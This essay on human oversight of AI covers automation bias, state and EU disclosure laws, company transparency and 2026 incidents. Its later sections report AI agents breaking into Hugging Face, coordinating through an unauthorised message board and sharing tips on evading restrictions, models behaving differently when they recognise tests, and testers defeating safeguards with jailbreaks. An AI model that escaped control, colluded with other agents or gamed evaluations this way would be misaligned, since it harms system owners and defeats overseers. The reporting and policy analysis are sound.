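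Human checking can also remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors probably catch these errors well because they were in the room and know what the patient said. They find omissions harder to spot because they have to notice that something is missing.

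The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are rushed, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier experiments on time limits had conflicting results and that the effect may depend on the task. Giving overseers more time is therefore not a reliable way to reduce automation bias.

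Supervising an AI system carefully can take longer than doing the work without it. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave the professionals more to review. They were not accepting every draft, but an employer that bought AI to save time has a reason to want them to check less carefully.

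Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who got used to doing colonoscopies with AI that pointed out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in only 22.4%. Something else that changed between the two periods may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, relying on the system made doctors less able to notice its mistakes.

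General training in how AI works is not enough. In one trial, wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had received such training. Professional training may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, the more advanced trainees were far less prone to automation bias, though only 20 residents took part. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less uncritically if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first gives them a view to compare with the AI's.

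Employers can also change the overseer's job. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends making it easy to disagree with the system, recording patterns of error, and maintaining overseers' expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that discussions of oversight have neglected how employers design the overseer's work. These measures could plausibly help, but they cost money.

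### From a product's users to the public

A programmer who trusts Claude Code may approve its actions without reading them, and a citizen who trusts the AI industry may see no need for inspectors. A person can have one kind of trust without the other, like the many people who dislike AI but use it every week. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, similarly separates the psychology of using a system from how institutions divide authority and accountability between people and AI.

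The encouraging findings about users carry over poorly to the public. Programmers can learn when to step in because they soon find out whether a program works, and Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to test. The public gets almost no such feedback on a developer's safety work, so it would struggle to tell when to step in, and it has no direct way to stop the work.

The discouraging findings may apply more readily, though to the officials who inspect AI companies on the public's behalf rather than to the public itself. An inspector who has read 50 clean safety reports is in much the same position as a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands. This is conjecture, and Engin acknowledges a lack of long-term evidence on how governance changes as AI advances. Engin also points out that developers keep updating their systems, so one that an authority has approved may behave differently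 after the next update. A good record can therefore lead users and inspectors to trust a system that has since changed.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down and might not make them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells autonomous agents, but the test with paid testers supports it. If a law required approval of every action, the public might feel reassured while reviewers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Regulators could instead require companies to plant harmless errors, as the research vendor did, and report how many their overseers catch.

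## What disclosure by AI companies has revealed and left out

Current disclosure laws for frontier AI developers deal mostly with safety procedures, risk assessments and accidents, and let companies decide much of what they measure. Regulators would have to write new rules to make companies report how many planted errors their overseers catch.

### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and other states have since copied much of it. According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, the largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also post a report on each new frontier model before they offer it to others. The law firm Freshfields says the report must summarise the company's risk assessments and their results and describe the role of outside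 evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years.

California's SB 53 gives state officials some information that the public doesn't get. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The law exempts these summaries, incident reports and employees' reports of danger from the state's public records law, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. The public will get annual summaries of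 incidents and whistleblower reports, starting in 2027. SB 53 also forbids companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It resembles California's law but also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further than either. Developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the audits don't begin until 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and checking compliance may mean confirming that a company followed a framework it wrote for itself.

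In the European Union, more of the information goes to officials. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, give their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Published | Sent to officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
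| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Risk management documents | Disclosure filings, incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Safety framework, from 2028 | Disclosures to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

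The American fines are tiny for the companies they cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and that both New York and California define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. OpenAI's revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), so it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would cost it about $1.2 billion. The American fines alone would rarely outweigh the advantage of hiding a serious problem, though a lawsuit could also embarrass a company.

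The state laws are modest because the stronger bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the measures that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have added mandatory audits, a regulatory board and a power to prohibit deployment.

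Even the modest laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### How open the companies are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

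The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The rise from 37 to 58 the year before was also partly due to the method, which let companies submit information they had never published. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, though the new indicators affected those scores too. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which is the clearest evidence of a real retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

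Many indicators concern topics such as training data and energy, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. The findings on safety tests are more relevant to human control. Companies usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a good test result may show only that the model memorized the answers.

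The rankings are also relevant to whether public opinion influences how developers behave. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The three most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better placed than the public to demand information before they buy. If so, companies' concern for their reputation ensures a minimum level of openness, but only customers with bargaining power can get much more.

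### Safety promises that change quietly

A company's published framework is useful to the public only if people notice when it changes. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change, and the EU Code requires a changelog. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a study of compliance, but it measures how openly companies revise their promises, not whether they break the law.

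Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks with what each company had said about the changes. Eight revisions that companies had explained contained 392 material changes, 64% of which the companies did not clearly identify. For about half of these, the company had at least mentioned that commitments of that kind were changing. Companies gave no hint of the rest, 30% of all the changes. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any explanation.

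Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold for AI that substantially sped up research, giving double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Across all the revisions, including xAI's, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

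There is no sign so far that SB 53 has helped. The share of changes that companies did not clearly identify was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. The percentages are also uncertain, because Claude models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The models' codings often differed on whether an explanation was clear but matched much more often on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, so the 30% figure is more dependable than the 64%.

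Zhu proposes that companies be required to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would take little work, since a company knows what it has edited. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions to its main safety policy, but not the largest one.

### Faults that outsiders found

Some disclosures have led to corrections, though the best-documented ones were private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers got past them with methods including coded messages and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

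Publishing the same information would probably have worked less well, because it would have revealed the weaknesses to attackers before anyone fixed them. Experiments on disclosure also suggest that most readers would not have studied it. But the companies had invited the testers and could have refused them access, so the public benefited from the testing without having any control over it.

Disclosure is harder to credit for the changes that followed a public incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI announced new security rules and a two-week pause in training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in itself, but the break-in alone would have been reason enough to pause.

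### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a change the company had not announced. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Dent (2026) repeated the report on 17 August in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

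OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so they disagree largely about whether the remaining arrangement still counts as a team.

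OpenAI's new arrangement, in which safety specialists work beside the engineers instead of in a central team, could be safer. The specialists may find problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can go unread. But the change may also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together, and it puts the people who judge a model inside the teams that want to release it. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, which is a reason to be suspicious. However, in early August it slowed work on a model whose hacking abilities had reached the company's own "critical" threshold, though it did not say who made that decision.

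The episode shows a limit of the disclosure laws. SB 53 requires a company to publish changes to its framework, but a company can reassign the people who carry it out and leave the text unchanged. OpenAI did not publicly name the executive in charge of this work until it disputed the press reports. Whistleblower protection matters because employees will often be the only people who know that a safety process has changed.

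### Models at work before release

Developers now use their most capable models internally before the public sees them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies have said about this. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By then, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. An agent that pursued the wrong goals while doing this work could corrupt its successor's training or sabotage the tests meant to catch it.

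People see very little of this work directly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total at 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so staff read about one in one to two million. That ratio overstates the problem, because AI systems first filter the flagged transcripts to find the most worrying. But if those systems share a blind spot with the agents they monitor, staff will never see the evidence.

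Even when monitoring works, people can be slow to act. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent's run.

Companies disclosed all these figures voluntarily. Their published model reports cover models at public release and include little about how the company uses AI to build the next one. California's officials receive quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU Code requires a description of how a developer uses a model in its own work. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither requirement specifies what the developer has to disclose. They want companies to reveal, among other things, how long their agents run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert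 reviews.

Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this information secret. Disclosure could expose trade secrets or help attackers evade safeguards, and news that one company had moved more computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This is sensible, but the public would have to trust those people to object when something was wrong.

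Outside evaluators may not see enough even when a company gives them access. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. The published version omitted most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway. Several companies have since expressed interest in having outside evaluators work on their premises.

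### What a good test result can hide

A complete and honest report can still mislead if the tests are poor. AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. In recent work that Pistillo and colleagues cite, standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A developer that reports a clean result on similar tests therefore gives the public only weak evidence that its model is safe.

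Developers also choose what to measure, and they tend to report what is easy to count. One popular figure, the share of code that AI writes, shows how much work a company has delegated but not whether anyone would notice sabotage. Readers can also easily miss the limits of a measurement. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports that it monitors "most" of the settings where it uses its frontier models.

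Companies could provide a better measure by reporting the share of planted errors that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government centre for AI standards develop such measures. Their employer, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for developers and might gain work from the proposal. But the proposal would also give the public a figure that companies could not improve just by producing more paperwork. The results might still be too favourable, because people and AI models both behave better when a situation looks like a test.

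There is an argument for letting developers choose the tests. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of requirements, those that hardly matter could take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while the biggest risks might not be on the list at all. He says Anthropic has seen this problem repeatedly in its own voluntary policies, which are much easier to change than a law. This is a good reason to let regulators update the required tests quickly, but a weaker one for letting a company choose the tests that decide whether it can sell its own product.

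### Amodei's case for a power to block release

In June 2026 Amodei argued that governments needed to go beyond transparency because the risks were no longer speculative. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he thought could disrupt banks, essential infrastructure and national security. He wanted advanced AI models to be regulated like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration tests and can ground.

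Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation licensed and inspected by the government. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

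A law requiring approval before release would address the problem of companies evaluating their own models, and it would give the findings consequences. It would do less about models used inside a company. A developer could use a dangerous model for months in its own research before asking to release it, and blocking the release would not undo any harm the model had already done to its successors. To close this gap, the law would also have to require approval before extensive internal use.

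Models that recognise tests could deceive outside testers too, so it matters whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. At one point Amodei writes that the government should block models that fail to meet high safety standards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The detailed proposal lets the government act when an assessment finds an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden on the government. If the tests were inconclusive, the first rule would stop a release and the second would allow it.

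### Capture and political abuse

Critics of mandatory approval worry that a regulator could come to see risks as developers do if it relies on them for information and hires from the same small group of experts. Private evaluators could be worse if developers choose and pay them, because strict evaluators would lose business to lenient ones. A large company such as Anthropic might even welcome expensive tests that smaller rivals could not afford, although a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies.

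A government could also abuse the power. Officials might hold up a model from a company that had criticised the president, or approve a friendly company's model despite bad results. Even without open threats, a developer that needed permission for every major release would have good reason to keep quiet about the government's failings. Amodei acknowledges the danger and would confine the power to the four named risks. He also wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't explain in his essay what that protection would be.

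These are strong objections to a careless approval system, but not to approval itself. Without approval, the developer decides whether to release the model, and it has a larger financial interest in release than any regulator does. The law could also make abuse harder by requiring the agency to publish its standards in advance, assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them, and give written reasons that a court could review quickly. Some reasons would have to stay secret, such as the details of how a model helped design a pathogen, but judges could still read them.

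Disclosure would then help the public check the regulator as well as the company. A bill in Congress could weaken that check. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and override state AI laws. If the override covered disclosure, California, New York and Illinois could no longer require their own reports from AI companies, even when a captured federal agency had approved those companies' models.

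## How companies and governments responded when the public objected

Legal powers to inspect AI developers or block their models are still mostly proposals, so people who object to a company's actions have had to put pressure on it in other ways. In 2025 and 2026 they deleted apps, protested outside offices, lobbied local councils and demanded action from politicians. Several of these campaigns got a response within days. Lasting changes were rarer and came mostly where objectors could withhold something the company needed.

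### Customers who left over a military contract

In February 2026 Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that the US Department of Defense would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human oversight. The Trump administration refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced it would take Anthropic's place. OpenAI said it had secured the same restrictions in a different way (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026).

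Some customers reacted the next day. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often on 28 February than the day before, compared with a usual daily change of 9%. New downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% the day after. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% on the 28th, roughly doubling in two days. By 2 March Claude had reached first place in Apple's American app store, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026).

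Euronews (2026) reported that a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to switch to smaller services with better privacy, or to Claude or Google's Gemini. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* puts the number who pledged to boycott OpenAI at 2.5 million. Altman spent the weekend defending the deal online. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* reports that on 2 March, three days after announcing it, he admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would add protections to the contract, but he did not offer to cancel it.

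The effect on ChatGPT's popularity seems to have been small. *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip, puts daily mobile users worldwide at 250.5 million after the backlash. If everyone who signed the pledge had been one of those users and had left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 1% of them. ContentGrip is not a strong source, and Sensor Tower's percentages cannot establish the size of the effect because they do not show how many people left or how many later came back.

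OpenAI still had a commercial reason to make concessions. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values the contract at $200 million. ChatGPT's standard subscription costs $20 a month, so losing about 830,000 subscribers for a year would cancel out that revenue. That is a third of the number who signed the pledge, though most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A frontier model can be worth tens of billions of dollars to its developer, so a boycott of this size would do much less to change a decision about releasing one.

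This is the best recent case for supporters of the consent argument. Customers distinguished between two companies and rewarded the one that had accepted a loss to keep its limits. But conditions were unusually favourable, because both companies faced the same demand in the same week and publicly gave opposite answers, and switching took a few minutes. Customers almost never get such a clear comparison of how two developers test their models. Some boycotters also had other complaints, including about political donations.

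The boycott's effect on human control is also hard to judge. The military uses the system on classified networks, where the public cannot check whether anyone follows the revised terms. The government had penalised the company that customers rewarded, so a developer that follows public opinion may have to defy a powerful client.

### The return of GPT-4o

Customers had won a fuller concession from OpenAI six months earlier, though for a worse cause. OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some described its removal as like losing a friend. Within a week OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before withdrawing it again.

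These users were defending GPT-4o, a model with a known fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to it because the update made the model flatter people too much. In the experiments on sycophancy, people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a neutral one, so the models that customers fight hardest to keep may be among the least trustworthy.

The episode matters for human control because control includes the ability to shut a system down. If enough paying customers object, they can keep a model running even if the model itself does not resist shutdown. However, OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, and it might have refused to restore the model if safety had been the reason. Users' attachment delayed the model's retirement by six months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, once it stood to upset relatively few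 customers. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could still mean several hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### Residents who can refuse a permit

Opponents of data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, have a power that app users lack, because a company needs planning permission and electricity to run one, and local officials who answer to voters can often refuse them. The journalist Jasmine Sun says in the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) that populist anger about AI in the United States has mostly taken the form of protests and votes against data centres.

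Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, with delays accounting for $46 billion. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to how much water and power it would use. The developer redesigned it to use far less water and pursued it outside the city limits. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another site in the region.

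Residents in both places got what they asked for, but their demands were mostly about water, electricity and land, and they had little effect on what AI companies do with the computers. A council can make a data centre quieter or force it to move to the next county, but it can't decide how a developer tests the models that run there.

Enough refusals could make computing power scarce and slow AI development as a whole. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centres, which would stop companies from moving to a county that would accept them. Companies could still build abroad, and a shortage of computing power would hold back careful and careless developers alike. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that President Trump backed more data centres at the event where he announced a safety pact with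 the industry.

Some opponents have turned to violence. Sun mentions a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Sun expects people to keep expressing their anger until they feel they share in AI's gains. If that is right, companies could calm much of the opposition with money and jobs, without making their models any easier to control.

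### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the second half of 2026, public objections turned to the danger that AI systems could escape control. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The company let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

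Claude models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged this behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in the four cases it examined.

These were the smaller failures that defenders of the consent argument expect to come first. Nobody was hurt, and people could still shut the agents down. The incidents also showed that the public does not reliably learn about such failures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, which researchers later uncovered. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips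 on evading restrictions.

### A resignation and a plan

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

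Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had given similar warnings for years with much less effect. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He had left the company two months before his shares were due to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which was one reason to take the post seriously. Like O'Neill's shop that takes back socks, he had accepted a cost that a less sincere person would probably have avoided.

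Politicians from both parties responded that week. Senator Chris Murphy accused companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Sanders arranged a briefing for senators.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a plan to slow the industry down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

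1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
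3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Under the plan it could keep training models, since "pacing" means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that it is. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. He adds that slowing down would also give the public more time to deliberate, but he does not propose any particular decision for it to make.

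### What rivals and the president accepted

Some of Anthropic's rivals had already agreed in principle. In August, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories included OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. In September, Altman said that companies would slow down or stop if safety fell behind. OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

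Trump changed his position several times. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September he hosted industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding".

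The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and a company can easily break a moral obligation when nobody can punish it. The accord's supporters could answer, as Amodei told reporters, that it was only a beginning. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

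On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under his director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they kept the United States from falling far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

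The accord is weak evidence that public opinion controls government policy. Public alarm may well have persuaded Trump to hold a summit on the danger two weeks after he called it a hoax. But it did not produce the independent safety standards and closer regulation that large majorities in the polls supported. Trump could satisfy the demand for action while leaving the companies to police themselves. In Mark Zuckerberg's view, one purpose of the audits was to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. That makes the accord closer to an effort to raise trust than to a way for the public to withhold it.

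### Officials who can compel answers

Government agencies and courts can act without a company's agreement. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC had started its investigation in the summer, before Coxon's resignation, so the September outcry could not have prompted it.

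California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which a boycott cannot do. Those documents could matter a good deal because the New York Times reported in September that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the company's leaders had dismissed their concerns.

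Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, doubts that liability law suits this kind of harm. Courts look for someone whose actions caused an injury, but a swarm's behaviour comes from thousands of small interactions that may each look harmless. This is a problem if a court has to work out which agent or instruction caused the damage. It is less of a problem for California's case as the state has framed it, because one company ran all the agents and chose all the safeguards.

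Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can fine developers and restrict their access to the European market. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. Fortunato also criticises the Act for evaluating models individually, much as bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis examined individual banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole.

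By early December none of these cases had produced a judgment, a fine or an order to change a product. The cases may still make companies more careful, as often happens once investigators are reading their emails. They may also make companies reluctant to write down their doubts.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The clearest result of the autumn is that outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' and was also working with SecureBio, a biological risk specialist, and Accenture, a consulting firm. The six METR team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

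Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand that METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as a Ukrainian-language report by Dmytro Sizov (2026) explains. This makes it harder for the company to suppress an embarrassing finding by claiming that it is confidential.

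METR's first big reports after the announcement came out on 5 November, but Anthropic had wider rights to redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company could redact anything that was not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the information also serves its interests as a competitor. Because of these wider rights, the November reports provide little evidence of how well the narrower rules will work.

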